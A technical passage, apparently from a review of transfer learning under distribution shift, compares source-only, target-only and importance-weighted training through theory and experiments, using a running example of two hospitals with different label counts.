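n_target = d · (n_source/d)^(1/r).

Source-only training has a better rate than target-only training until the number of target labels exceeds this value. The table uses d = 10, which corresponds to a linear boundary on nine inputs.

| r | Target labels that match 100,000 source labels | Target labels that match a million | Source labels per target label, at a million |
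|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 320 |
| 4 | 100 | 180 | 5,600 |

When r is above 1, the number of A's labels that one of B's labels is worth depends on how many B has. If B doubles its labels, A needs four times as many as before to match when r is 2, and sixteen times as many when r is 4. Hospital B's 60 labels match A's 100,000 when r is about 5.

Differences in noise can matter as much as the exponent. Suppose r is 2 and A has a million labels. If A's labels are nearly noise-free near the boundary and B's are as noisy as the theory allows, the two terms are equal at about a million target labels, as if r were 1. If the noise levels are reversed, the terms are equal at about 180 target labels.

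Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider a hospital that can buy labels from either population at different prices. Their procedure spends equal and growing amounts on both, and stops when either sample is enough to guarantee the desired error. Its total cost is close to the cost of buying only the cheaper of the two sufficient samples, even though it never estimates the exponent. The procedure needs unlabelled target inputs and assumes that the same classifier is best at both hospitals.

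### Choosing without knowing the exponent

B does not know r, so it cannot tell which side of the crossover it is on. It could train both classifiers, hold back some of its labels and keep whichever does better on them. But with 30 patients held back, an error rate near 10% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. If the excess error is 0.1% for source-only training and 5% for target-only training, the test can easily pick the worse classifier. In general the comparison adds an error of order 1/√n_target, which may be much larger than the error of a classifier trained on A's huge sample.

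Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this by using the two samples one after the other:

1. Find the classifier with the lowest error on A's records, and keep every classifier whose error is too close to that for A's sample to separate them.
2. Among the classifiers kept, choose the one with the lowest error on B's labelled records.

The first step keeps only classifiers with low excess error at A, so the definition of r limits the error at B of whichever one the second step picks. If the same classifier is best at both hospitals, the first step also keeps that one, so the second step does at least as well as the target-only rate. The procedure therefore achieves the better of the two rates, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring knowledge of r.

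The first step keeps a classifier if its error on A's records exceeds the lowest by at most c√(D·a) + c·a. Here D is the share of A's records on which the two classifiers disagree, c is a constant that the theory leaves unspecified, and

a = (d/n) log(n/d) + (1/n) log(1/δ),

where n is the number of A's records and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With 100,000 records, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, a classifier that disagrees with the best on 10% of the records survives if its error is within about 1.1 points.

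If A's best classifier is a poor one for B, the first step may discard every useful classifier. A second version reverses the roles. It keeps the classifiers with close to the lowest error on B's labels, then picks the one with the lowest error on A's records. This preserves the target-only guarantee even when the source is misleading. But with 60 labels and the same settings, a is 0.35, so the procedure would keep any classifier whose error is within 35 percentage points of the lowest. That rules out very little, so the result would be close to source-only training. The guarantee still holds because the target-only guarantee for 60 labels is just as weak.

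The problem is harder when the family of classifiers must also be chosen. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that source data can help with this choice, but that in some situations no procedure can match one given the distributions in advance, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

### When both samples together beat either one

The finding that one sample is enough concerns the worst case among all pairs of populations with a given exponent. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) shows that some pairs are much more favourable. Suppose two rules diagnose A's scans perfectly, one using the lesion and the other using a mark left only by the scanner for sick patients. At B the mark is unrelated to the disease, so the second rule is wrong half the time. A's labels can't separate the two rules, however many there are, but ten of B's almost certainly can, since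 the second rule has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all ten right. Without A's labels, ten of B's would be far too few to learn to read scans.

The exponent r is infinite in this example because the second rule has no excess error at A and a large one at B. It does not reflect that A's labels have already eliminated all but two rules. Hanneke and Kpotufe replace it with a quantity that measures how bad a classifier can be at B if it performs well on both samples. They call the cases where this gives a faster rate the strong transfer regime.

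They also prove that this regime does not occur when both the loss and the family of predictors are convex, as in linear regression with squared loss. In those cases the better of the two samples again determines the rate.

Several common methods, including choosing a predictor with a held-out target sample and training on the pooled data, fail in general to achieve even the better of the two single-sample rates. A procedure like fine-tuning achieves that rate outside the strong regime if the same predictor is best for both populations, but otherwise may do worse than target-only training. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method keeps sets of predictors that each sample cannot rule out, and it is nearly optimal in both regimes. For linear regression, it reduces to an efficiently solvable optimisation problem.

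Two samples can also complement each other by covering different patients. In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, Zhou and Yang (2025) study regression with a single input that is uniform on [0, 1] in the target. The source density is proportional to x^(a−1), so it vanishes at zero. A's source records determine the relation between input and outcome precisely over most of the range, and B's target records fill in the part near zero. Estimation error shrinks at a faster rate with both samples than with the better one alone if a is above 2 + 1/(2β), where β is the smoothness of the relation, and the number of target labels lies between two limits.

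For a = 4, β = 1 and 100,000 source labels, these limits are about 320 and 100,000 target labels. The gain is largest at about 5,600 target labels, where the two samples are equally good alone and combining them divides the squared error by about 2.6. B's 60 labels would be too few to improve the rate. Zhou and Yang's simulations matched the predicted pattern, but they also show that the advantage grows slowly. With β = 0.9, the theory predicts that it increases by only about a quarter as the source grows from 3,000 to 100,000 examples.

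### Unreliable sources

If the best classifiers at A and B differ, source-only training has an error that no amount of source data removes. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, calculate when such a source is still worth using. For logistic regression with standard normal inputs, of which s out of d matter, the best achievable excess error is of order

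min{ s log d / n_source + Δ², s log d / n_target },

up to logarithmic factors. Δ is the largest angle, in radians, that the two populations' coefficient vectors are allowed to form. If three of ten inputs matter and B has 60 labels, A's large sample improves the rate when the angle is below about 19 degrees. With 6,000 labels at B, the limit falls to about 2 degrees.

The method estimates each patient's risk from B's labels. If the estimate is far enough from 50%, the method uses it to make the prediction. Otherwise, it uses a classifier trained on A's records. With suitable settings, this nearly achieves the target-only rate even when the source is useless. However, for the nearest-neighbour version with ten inputs and 60 labels, the recommended distance from 50% is more than 50 percentage points, so A's classifier would make every prediction.

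Some differences between hospitals are easier to learn. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, describe a source that records people as at risk of a disease only if a test has found a risk. Suppose 40% of those at risk have been tested, regardless of their other measurements. Someone with a true risk of 60% then appears in the source with a risk of 24%. The source still ranks people correctly, but the right cut-off is 20% instead of 50%. A classifier can therefore learn the ranking from A's labels and needs B's labels only to set the cut-off.

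Reeve and colleagues allow a different cut-off in each of L groups that a decision tree defines. In a simple version of their setting, the source helps if φ²·n_source is much larger than n_target and L is much smaller than n_target^(d/(d+3)), where d is the number of inputs and φ measures how strongly the recorded risk rises with the true one. In the example, φ is 0.4, so A's 100,000 records count as 16,000. With ten inputs and 60 target labels, L must be well below 23, so B could learn a few cut-offs but not one for every kind of patient.

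Their method uses held-out target labels to make the final choice between source-based and target-based classifiers. Because they assume that few patients have a risk near 50%, the extra error from this choice can be smaller than 1/√n_target. With a typical strength of this assumption, it is of order n_target^(−2/3). For 30 labels, n_target^(−2/3) is 0.10, compared with 0.18 for 1/√n_target.

### What the rates leave undecided

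Constant factors can greatly change the crossover. Under covariate shift, if the family contains the best possible classifier and no weight exceeds M, a classifier's excess error at B is at most M times its excess error at A. The exponent is therefore 1, so the table treats a million source labels as worth a million target labels. But C can be as large as M. If M is 100 and both hospitals have the noisiest kind of labels, source-only training on a million labels has an error bound of 100 × √(10/1,000,000), or 0.32. Target-only training has the same bound with just 100 labels. The exponent is the same whether the ratio is usually small or often near 100. The second moment of the weights, which determined the penalty for weighted training, can differ between these cases.

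B also has no practical way to measure r. The definition of r covers every classifier in the family, including some that differ from the best one on very few patients, and B cannot measure such small differences with 60 labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedures avoid estimating r, but B still cannot use them to work out how many more labels it would need to do better without A.

The lower bounds describe the hardest problems, which may not resemble the one B faces. For the fixed-family rate, the proof shows only that, for some pair of populations, the error exceeds an unspecified constant times the rate with probability at least 2%. An ordinary pair of hospitals could be much easier, as in the scanner example, so measured crossovers are better evidence about particular datasets.

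The crossover formula also assumes that B trains the same family of classifiers on either sample, but B could train a simpler family on its own 60 labels. Suppose r is 4, A has a million labels, and a family with d = 3 is nearly as accurate for B's patients as the one with d = 10. If the noise is equal and low, target-only training with the simpler family matches source-only training with the larger one at about 53 labels instead of 180, so B's 60 labels would be enough without A's million.

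## Experiments that compare reweighting with training on the target sample alone

Several studies have trained both a reweighted classifier and a target-only classifier on the same data, which gives Hospital B more direct evidence than minimax rates do. All of these studies allow for joint shift. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider labelled target examples essential in that setting, in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*. In the experiments below, the small labelled sample is usually the only target data, so target inputs are scarce as well as labels.

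### Dynamic importance weighting

Estimating weights directly from the inputs works badly for photographs, where even a small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) replaced 40% of the source labels with random wrong ones and applied kernel mean matching to the raw images. The reweighted network classified 44% of the target photographs correctly, compared with 70% for an unweighted network.

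A neural network can condense each photograph into a few informative features. Fang and colleagues prove that if these features preserve all the information in the photograph and its label, their density ratio equals the original ratio. But good features come from a network that already classifies the target well, and training that network requires the weights, a problem they call circular dependence.

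One workaround is to train a first network without weights, use its features to estimate the weights once, and then train a second network with those weights. On CIFAR-10 this reached 66%, below the unweighted network. The first network had learned from the wrong labels, so its features were biased too.

Dynamic importance weighting instead updates the weights and the network together. The version that Fang and colleagues recommend reduces each example to a single number, its current loss. Each training step has four parts:

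1. Draw a small batch of source examples and a small batch of labelled target examples.
2. Compute the current network's loss on every example in both batches.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the source losses resemble the target losses.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted average of the source losses.

The next step computes new weights for the updated network.

Suppose the losses take only two values, low and high. If 40% of the source batch and 10% of the target batch have a high loss, the high-loss source examples get a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the others get 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. When many source labels are wrong, the high-loss examples are often the mislabelled ones, so the method reduces their influence on training.

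These weights need not equal the density ratio. They only have to make the weighted source loss match the target loss for the current network:

(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≈ (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(tⱼ), uⱼ),

where uⱼ is the label of target example tⱼ. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, which makes the problem easier, but it also means that the method can miss a shift. If the network has the same mix of losses among older and younger patients, the losses do not reveal that B's patients are older. The weighted average then gives the right risk for the current network, but the next adjustment may still suit A's patients better than B's.

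The method also depends on how well the target sample represents the losses at B. If the network has a high loss on 20% of B's patients, a sample of 60 contains 12 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The weights of the high-loss source records are therefore uncertain by about a quarter.

### Results when the source covers the target

Fang and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. In some tests, 40% of the source labels were wrong. In others, two of the ten classes were 100 or 200 times rarer than the rest in the source but as common as the rest in the target. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

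| Dataset and shift | Target labels | Target-only | No weights | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, wrong labels | 1,000 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 1,000 | 45.6 | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100, wrong labels | 1,000 | 10.8 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100-to-1 imbalance | 100 | 63.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 200-to-1 imbalance | 100 | 63.4 | 79.1 | 81.4 |

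Target-only training came last every time. Training without weights also beat it, so the source data were useful even without a correction. The unweighted networks were also trained on the target examples, so this was a simple form of pooling.

In the imbalance tests, weighting contributed little. Dynamic weighting beat unweighted training by 0.5 and 2.3 points, while accuracy varied by one or two points between runs. Networks trained with the true weights scored 83.3% and 80.2%, so errors in the weights cannot explain the small gain. One possible reason is that the effect of weights fades in deep networks. Another is that the source contained only 40 or 20 images of each rare class, and weighting cannot make those images more varied. The true weights reduce the effective size of the 100-to-1 source from about 32,000 to 1,900 by the usual formula.

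Weights helped much more when source labels were wrong, which is a mild conditional shift. If 40% of labels change to a random other class, 60% of the photographs of cats still carry the label "cat", and no other label is nearly as common. The wrong labels make learning harder, but the best classifier for the source is still the best for the target. In the earlier drug example, most severe patients had complications at A and most did not at B, so the best classifier for A was not the best for B.

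### Faster weighting on a larger dataset

Dynamic weighting fully solves a matching problem for every batch, which is too slow for very large datasets. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* avoids this by storing each example's latest weight and improving it by one small step when the example reappears. It also allows other estimators, including KLIEP and least-squares fitting, in place of kernel mean matching.

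The main test used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Again 40% of the source labels were wrong, and the target sample had 20,000 correctly labelled images, or about 20 per class. Target-only training reached 11.6% accuracy, unweighted training 57.7%, and the four weighted versions between 63.3% and 65.9%. Accelerated weighting cut the training time per pass through the data by over 95%.

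The paper also varied the number of correct target labels on CIFAR-10.

| Correct target labels | Original dynamic weighting | Accelerated, least squares | Accelerated, KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 86.1 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| 1,000 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 87.1 |

With KLIEP, ten labels were almost as good as a thousand. This is probably possible because the labelling errors are random. A partly trained network already has higher losses on most of the wrong labels, so a few correct examples are enough to establish what a normal loss is. Hospital B could not expect the same result if hospital A defined the disease differently. A's labels would then be consistent with one another, so the network could learn A's definition with low losses, and ten patients from B might include none whom the two definitions would classify differently.

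### When the target has regions the source lacks

In all these tests, the source contained every kind of example found in the target. Otherwise, the reweighting identity becomes an inequality. Fang and colleagues, in their 2023 work on support shift, split the target risk into the part that the source covers and the part that it doesn't:

R_q(f) = E_p[w ℓ(f(x), y)] + Σ_outside q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) > E_p[w ℓ(f(x), y)].

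The second term covers target examples outside the source's support. It is positive because losses such as the logistic loss are never exactly zero, so leaving it out makes every classifier look better than it is. The omission affects training only if the term differs between classifiers, as when two classifiers do equally well on the covered part but differ on the rest.

Their four-square problem, described earlier, shows both possibilities. The 200 source points are red in the top left square and blue in the bottom left one. Each of these squares holds half of the source and a quarter of the target, so every source point has a weight of one half. Because the weights are equal, reweighted training is the same as source-only training. The simplest boundary is a horizontal line between the two squares. If the right squares are also red at the top and blue at the bottom, extending the line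 classifies everything correctly. If their colours are reversed, it misclassifies the whole right side, and accuracy is 50%. The source data and weights are identical in both versions, so only target labels from the right side can distinguish the two.

### Generalised importance weighting

The method that Fang and colleagues propose adds those labels to the training data. Let α be the share of the target that the source covers, q_in the distribution of those covered examples, and q_out the distribution of the others. The target risk is then

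R_q(f) = α E_p[(q_in/p) ℓ] + (1 − α) E_(q_out)[ℓ].

The source estimates the first term after reweighting, and the target sample estimates the second directly. If the source covers everything, α is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary importance weighting. In practice, it has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the source and use it to extract features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the source features. This method learns the region where the source examples lie, without needing any examples from outside it.
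3. Use it to sort the labelled target examples into covered and uncovered ones, and estimate α by the covered share.
4. Train the network on the source with dynamic weights matched to the covered target examples, plus the unweighted losses of the uncovered ones.

The third step uses only inputs, so if both hospitals see the same kinds of patients but one diagnosis never occurs at A for some of them, the method still treats those patients as covered. Fang and colleagues consider such cases very rare.

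The uncovered examples have a large influence. In one experiment, 12 of 20 target images were uncovered. With 20,000 source images, each of those 12 would count 2,500 times as much as an average source image. If 5% of B's patients are of a kind that A never admits, only about three of B's 60 labelled patients would come from that group, and the classifier would depend on them for the whole group.

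### When target-only training wins

Fang and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. In MNIST, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The source had only the digits 0 to 3, and the target had either all ten digits or only 2 to 9. In Color-MNIST, the task was to recognise the digit. The source digits were all red, while the target digits were red, green or blue in equal numbers. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, and the source had only two of the five original classes in each group. For example, the source had bears and leopards, while the target also had lions, tigers and wolves.

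The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows add an imbalance in the source, where ten of the 20 groups are 10 or 100 times rarer than the others.

| Task | Target labels | Target-only | Dynamic weights | Fine-tuning | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 20 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, digits 2 to 9 | 16 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Color-MNIST | 2 per digit | 31.2 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
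| CIFAR-20 | 1,000 | 28.6 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-20, 10-to-1 imbalance | 1,000 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-20, 100-to-1 imbalance | 1,000 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 40.3 |

Dynamic weighting did worse than target-only training in two of the six cases, although both used the same target labels. Dynamic weighting used the labels only to set the weights, whereas target-only training trained the classifier on them directly.

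#### Partly overlapping digits

On MNIST, the result depended on how much of the target the source covered. The source covers four of the target's ten digits in the first row and two of its eight in the second. If the network trained with dynamic weighting classified covered digits almost perfectly, it got about 67% of the uncovered digits right in both cases. On that assumption, its overall accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1% mainly because the source covered a smaller share of the target's digits. Target-only training had two examples of every digit in both cases, and its accuracy hardly changed. By this calculation, the source had to cover a little over a third of the target's digits for dynamic weighting to beat target-only training.

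Dynamic weighting's score of 39.5% on Color-MNIST has a similar explanation, since a network that is perfect on red digits and guesses among ten classes for the other colours would score 40%. Dynamic weighting beat target-only training on this dataset only because two coloured examples of each digit were too few to learn from.

#### Photographs with rare classes

On CIFAR-20, dynamic weighting scored nearly twice as high as training on the target sample alone, although the source lacked three fifths of the target's classes. The target sample had only ten photographs of each original class, while the source had about 20,000 photographs, and training on photographs of bears and leopards helps a network recognise lions.

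The 100-to-1 imbalance removed most of that advantage. Ten of the groups had only about ten source photographs each, compared with 50 in the target sample. The correct class weights are about 50 for these rare groups and 0.5 for the others. With those weights, the roughly 10,100 remaining source photographs have an effective size of about 400, which is less than the 1,000 labelled target photographs. With the 10-to-1 imbalance, the effective size is about 3,600, and dynamic weighting still did better than training on the target sample alone.

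A network that kept its accuracy on the common groups but never recognised the rare ones would score half of 55.8%, or about 28%. The actual score of 26.4% is close to this, so the weights probably did little to improve accuracy on the rare groups.

#### Why the generalised method did better

The generalised method beat target-only training, dynamic weighting and fine-tuning in every row. But density ratios can explain little of its success in the first four rows. When only the support changes, every source example that can also occur in the target has the same true weight. If the target is wider than the source, as in the four-square problem, all source examples therefore have equal weight. The method's advantage over dynamic weighting there comes from training on target examples that the source doesn't cover.

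CCSA also uses target labels in training, but it brings the features of same-class images from both samples closer together instead of estimating weights. It scored 94.4% on MNIST with all ten digits and 60.9% on CIFAR-20, but fell to 34.8% on CIFAR-20 with the 100-to-1 imbalance, below the generalised method.

Sorting the target examples correctly also matters. On MNIST with 20% of the source labels wrong, Fang and colleagues deliberately treated 70% of the uncovered examples as covered, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 86.8%. Treating covered examples as uncovered lowered it only to 93.6%. So if B is unsure whether A covers some kind of patient, assuming that A doesn't is safer, at least in problems like this one.

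### Artificial shifts and weak baselines

Covered and uncovered examples were unusually easy to separate in the support-shift experiments. On all three datasets, the one-class method's scores for the two groups formed separate peaks. A new digit or colour is clearly different from anything in the source, but hospitals are more likely to differ by degrees. Hospital A may treat few patients over 90 rather than none, and Hospital B could not easily tell from 60 records whether such patients are rare or missing at A. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the target sample must come from exactly the target population and must not be very small, and that training directly on the uncovered examples could cause overfitting.

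The comparisons with dynamic and generalised weighting also used target-only networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-20, such a network must learn from 1,000 photographs both how to recognise shapes and textures and which of 20 groups each photograph belongs to. A target-only classifier could instead be a small one trained on features from a network pretrained on other photographs. Those features would replace much of what the source data taught the reweighted classifier about images in general, so the gap between the two classifiers would probably shrink. A fair comparison would give both the same pretrained features.

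The 32-label tests on census data, described earlier, did use features from a pretrained language model, but they had no target-only classifier.

Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage in the 2023 experiments. The network made only ten passes through the source before training on the target sample, while the weighted methods used the source throughout training. Ten passes may be enough for digits but are probably too few for a network learning to classify photographs from scratch. This may be why fine-tuning easily beat dynamic weighting on digits but lost to it on the balanced version of CIFAR-20.

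The 2023 study also did not report results for unweighted training on the source sample or on the pooled samples, so it does not show how much the weights contributed.

### Separating the weights from the extra data

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, include those missing comparisons. Their method trains on both samples at once by minimising

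β R̂_target(f) + (1 − β) R̂_weighted source(f).

Here β sets how much the target sample counts, and the source weights are relative density ratios. Setting β to 1 gives target-only training, and setting every source weight to 1 gives ordinary pooling. The same study can therefore measure the benefit of the source data separately from the benefit of weighting them.

The study covers learning without individual labels, where the only label information is the share of positive records in each of two groups. For instance, 80% of the patients in one group might be sick and 20% in the other. If the average of some measurement is 0.62 in the first group and 0.38 in the second, the averages for sick and healthy patients must be 0.7 and 0.3. The method calculates the average loss for each class in the same way and uses these averages to estimate the weights and the risk.

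In one set of tests, the target sample had ordinary individual labels, which is closer to Hospital B's situation. Each test used 20, 100 or 200 target labels and 5,000 source records, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the source labels wrong. Kumagai and colleagues created two artificial shifts in each of three image datasets. In the first, the target contained some kinds of images that the source lacked. In the second, they swapped the labels of four of the ten original classes in the source, so a model trained on the source would learn the wrong answer for those classes. The diabetes data had a natural shift, with white non-Hispanic survey respondents as the source and other racial groups as the target. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

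| Task and shift | Target-only | Source-only | Pooled, no weights | Pooled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new kinds | 81.8 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| MNIST, swapped labels | 81.0 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, new kinds | 96.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, swapped labels | 92.9 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, new kinds | 75.6 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, swapped labels | 74.6 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
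| Diabetes | 67.6 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Weighting improved on plain pooling of the source and target data by 0.3 points on average and by at most 0.7. Adding the source data helped much more on some tasks. Pooling without weights beat target-only training by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 with new kinds of images and by about five points on diabetes.

Weights helped more when the target sample also lacked individual labels. On MNIST with swapped labels, pooling scored 69.2% without weights and 72.1% with them, while target-only training scored 73.3%. Target-only training also beat weighted pooling on Fashion-MNIST with swapped labels, by 89.3% to 88.4%. In these two tasks, the source data were misleading about many examples, and the target sample was large enough to learn the task fairly well. On CIFAR-10 with swapped labels, target-only training scored 2.6 points lower than weighted pooling, probably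 because photographs are harder to learn from a small sample.

Every method had some extra help in these comparisons, because choosing its settings took another 200 target records. In the tests without individual labels, the target training samples had only 100, 200 or 300 records, and the target-only network could have trained on many of the extra 200.

#### Natural shifts

Kumagai and colleagues ran larger tests on the diabetes data and on a second natural shift, in which the task was to predict who receives food stamps in different regions of the United States. Both tests had 12,000 source records and 300 target records, again without individual labels.

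| Task | Target-only | Source-only | Pooled, no weights | Pooled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 64.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Food stamps | 63.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

The source data clearly helped in both cases, but weighting it made no real difference. Training on the source alone did as well as the methods that used both samples, so the shifts seem to have caused little loss in performance that the target records could correct.

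The target-only result on the diabetes data is less conclusive because the model was a neural network with 142 inputs and several layers of 128 units, which is a lot to fit with 300 records. A simpler model might have come closer to the source-only score, but Kumagai and colleagues used the same network for every method.

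## Choosing and combining methods when target labels are few

Hospital B has only 60 target records, so it cannot set aside 200 extra ones for choosing settings, as Kumagai and colleagues did. It must use the same 60 to decide whether A's data are relevant, which method to apply and how strongly to correct. Some of these decisions don't require diagnoses, so B can start with the inputs alone.

### What the inputs can reveal

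The effective sample size is the easiest figure to compute. If the weights reduce A's 100,000 records to an effective 40, weighted training has less information than B's own labels provide. A large effective size is less informative, because badly estimated weights can still be fairly even.

Another measure of the shift is how accurately a classifier can tell source from target, averaging its accuracy on A's patients and on B's. For the Gaussian populations in the earlier table, the best possible average is Φ(|m|/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A best average of 80% corresponds to an effective size of about 5,900 for A's 100,000 records, 90% to about 140, and 95% to about 2. With 60 target patients, a measured average of 80% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. A classifier with so few target examples will also usually fall short of the best accuracy,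 so the true shift may be larger than the measured accuracy implies.

B should also look for patients who are unlike anyone at A. It can measure the distance from each of A's patients to the nearest other patient at A, and note the distance that only 1% of them exceed. If B's patients came from the same population, four or more of the 60 would be farther than that from the nearest patient at A only about three times in a thousand. Four such patients would be good evidence that A has few or no patients like some of B's. This check works best with few inputs, since with many inputs almost every patient is far from every other.

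None of these checks can detect conditional shift. In the drug example, each would give the same result for Hospitals B and C.

The same limit applies to estimates of a classifier's error at B. Amoukou and colleagues divide each input, and the classifier's predictions, into ten bins. They reweight the source until the share of patients in every bin matches the target, then compute the weighted error. They report estimates 30–70% more accurate than those of competing methods. But with only 60 patients from B, each bin would hold about six of them. Their error bound also includes the lowest total error that any one classifier can have on the reweighted source and the target. If that total is large, they write, no reweighting method can be expected to estimate the target error accurately.

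### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the flattening exponent or the strength of a penalty. Ordinary cross-validation splits A's records into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It therefore picks settings that suit A's patients. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each test loss by its density ratio:

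(1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Tⱼ|) Σ_{(x,y) in Tⱼ} w(x) ℓ(f̂ⱼ(x), y),

where Tⱼ is the j-th part and f̂ⱼ is the classifier trained on the others.

The test records played no part in training f̂ⱼ, so the reweighting identity applies to it as to any fixed classifier. If one record is left out at a time, the expected value of the average is exactly the expected target risk of training on n − 1 records. The method is only "nearly" unbiased because B will train on all n. The proof works for any loss, model or training method, but it requires exact weights and covariate shift. The same argument covers label shift if class weights replace the input weights.

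In a simulation with 150 source records, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve and used cross-validation to choose the flattening exponent. The average target error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. In a classification problem with 500 source records, the error rates were 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation.

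They also tested the method on 14 sets of brain recordings, where the task was to recognise which of two movements a person intended. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three sets and never did worse. But the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on test sets of 112 recordings, or one or two recordings per set.

#### Where the weights mislead

Weighted cross-validation cannot reveal that its assumption is wrong. In the drug example, it would select the classifier that flags severe patients over the one that flags nobody, although the first has the higher error at B.

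Weighted error also cannot be used to choose between sets of weights. Sugiyama and colleagues explain in the paper that introduced KLIEP that the scores are meaningful only once the weights are fixed. In the earlier age example, the same classifier had a weighted error of 18% with the correct weights and 12% with all weights equal to 1, so picking the weights with the lowest error would have selected no correction. KLIEP therefore tests its weights on target inputs instead.

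Large weights can also let a few test records determine the score. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out that any variance in the estimated weights passes directly into the validation score.

The errors are also lopsided. In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) simulated a source whose standard deviation was three quarters of the target's. Most small samples gave an estimate below the true risk, and a few gave one far above it. With two validation records, underestimates were twice as common as overestimates, and the errors led to poor choices of settings. The effect had nearly vanished by 32 records. But this was a mild shift in a single input, and the weights had a second moment of only 1.6, so a stronger shift would probably need many more records.

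A *control variate* can reduce the variance. The true weights average 1 over the source, so if the weights in a sample average more than 1, the weighted error is probably too high. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, subtract a multiple of the excess:

(1/n) Σ [wᵢ ℓᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1)].

The best β multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses. This reduces the variance by 24% in the age example. Kouw and colleagues tested the method with 50 source records and estimated weights. It made almost no difference on average, but it prevented a sharp rise in target error in the 10% of samples whose weights varied most. The variance still grows without limit as the source narrows.

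Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for new populations. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) compares adaptation methods under realistic validation. On real data, reweighting often performed close to source-only training, and the paper suggests incomplete coverage as one explanation. Under simulated covariate shift, weights helped a linear classifier significantly but a flexible one very little.

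### What a held-out target sample can decide

Testing a classifier on B's own labels requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but the result is noisy. Suppose the first of two classifiers is right and the second wrong on 8% of B's patients, and the reverse is true on 4%. Their accuracies then differ by 4 points, and exactly one of them is right on 12% of patients. The per-patient difference in correctness has a variance of 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.118, so the accuracy difference estimated from n labels has a standard error of √(0.118/n).

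With 100 labels, the standard error is 3.4 points, nearly as large as the difference. B would need about 300 labels for the difference to equal two standard errors. With all 60 of its labels, the standard error is 4.4 points, and B would pick the worse classifier nearly one time in five.

Testing both classifiers on the same patients is essential. If their error rates were 16% and 20% and they were tested on separate groups of 100 patients, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points instead of 3.4.

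A small sample can still reveal a large failure. In the drug example, the classifier that flags severe patients and the one that flags nobody disagree on 75% of patients, and their error rates at B differ by 36 points. With about 20 labels, that difference is two standard errors. B can therefore use its labels to reject a badly wrong source, even though it can't rank methods that perform similarly.

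When many methods are compared, the best one's score is too optimistic. If ten classifiers all have a true error rate of 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, the one that does best on 60 patients will typically show an error rate of about 12%. The effect is smaller when the classifiers' mistakes are related, but it does not disappear.

#### The cost of holding labels back

B cannot train a classifier on the same labels it uses to test it. In linear regression with four coefficients, sampling noise in n training labels adds about 4/n of the noise variance to the squared error. Training on 30 labels instead of 60 therefore raises the added error from about 7% to 13% of the noise variance.

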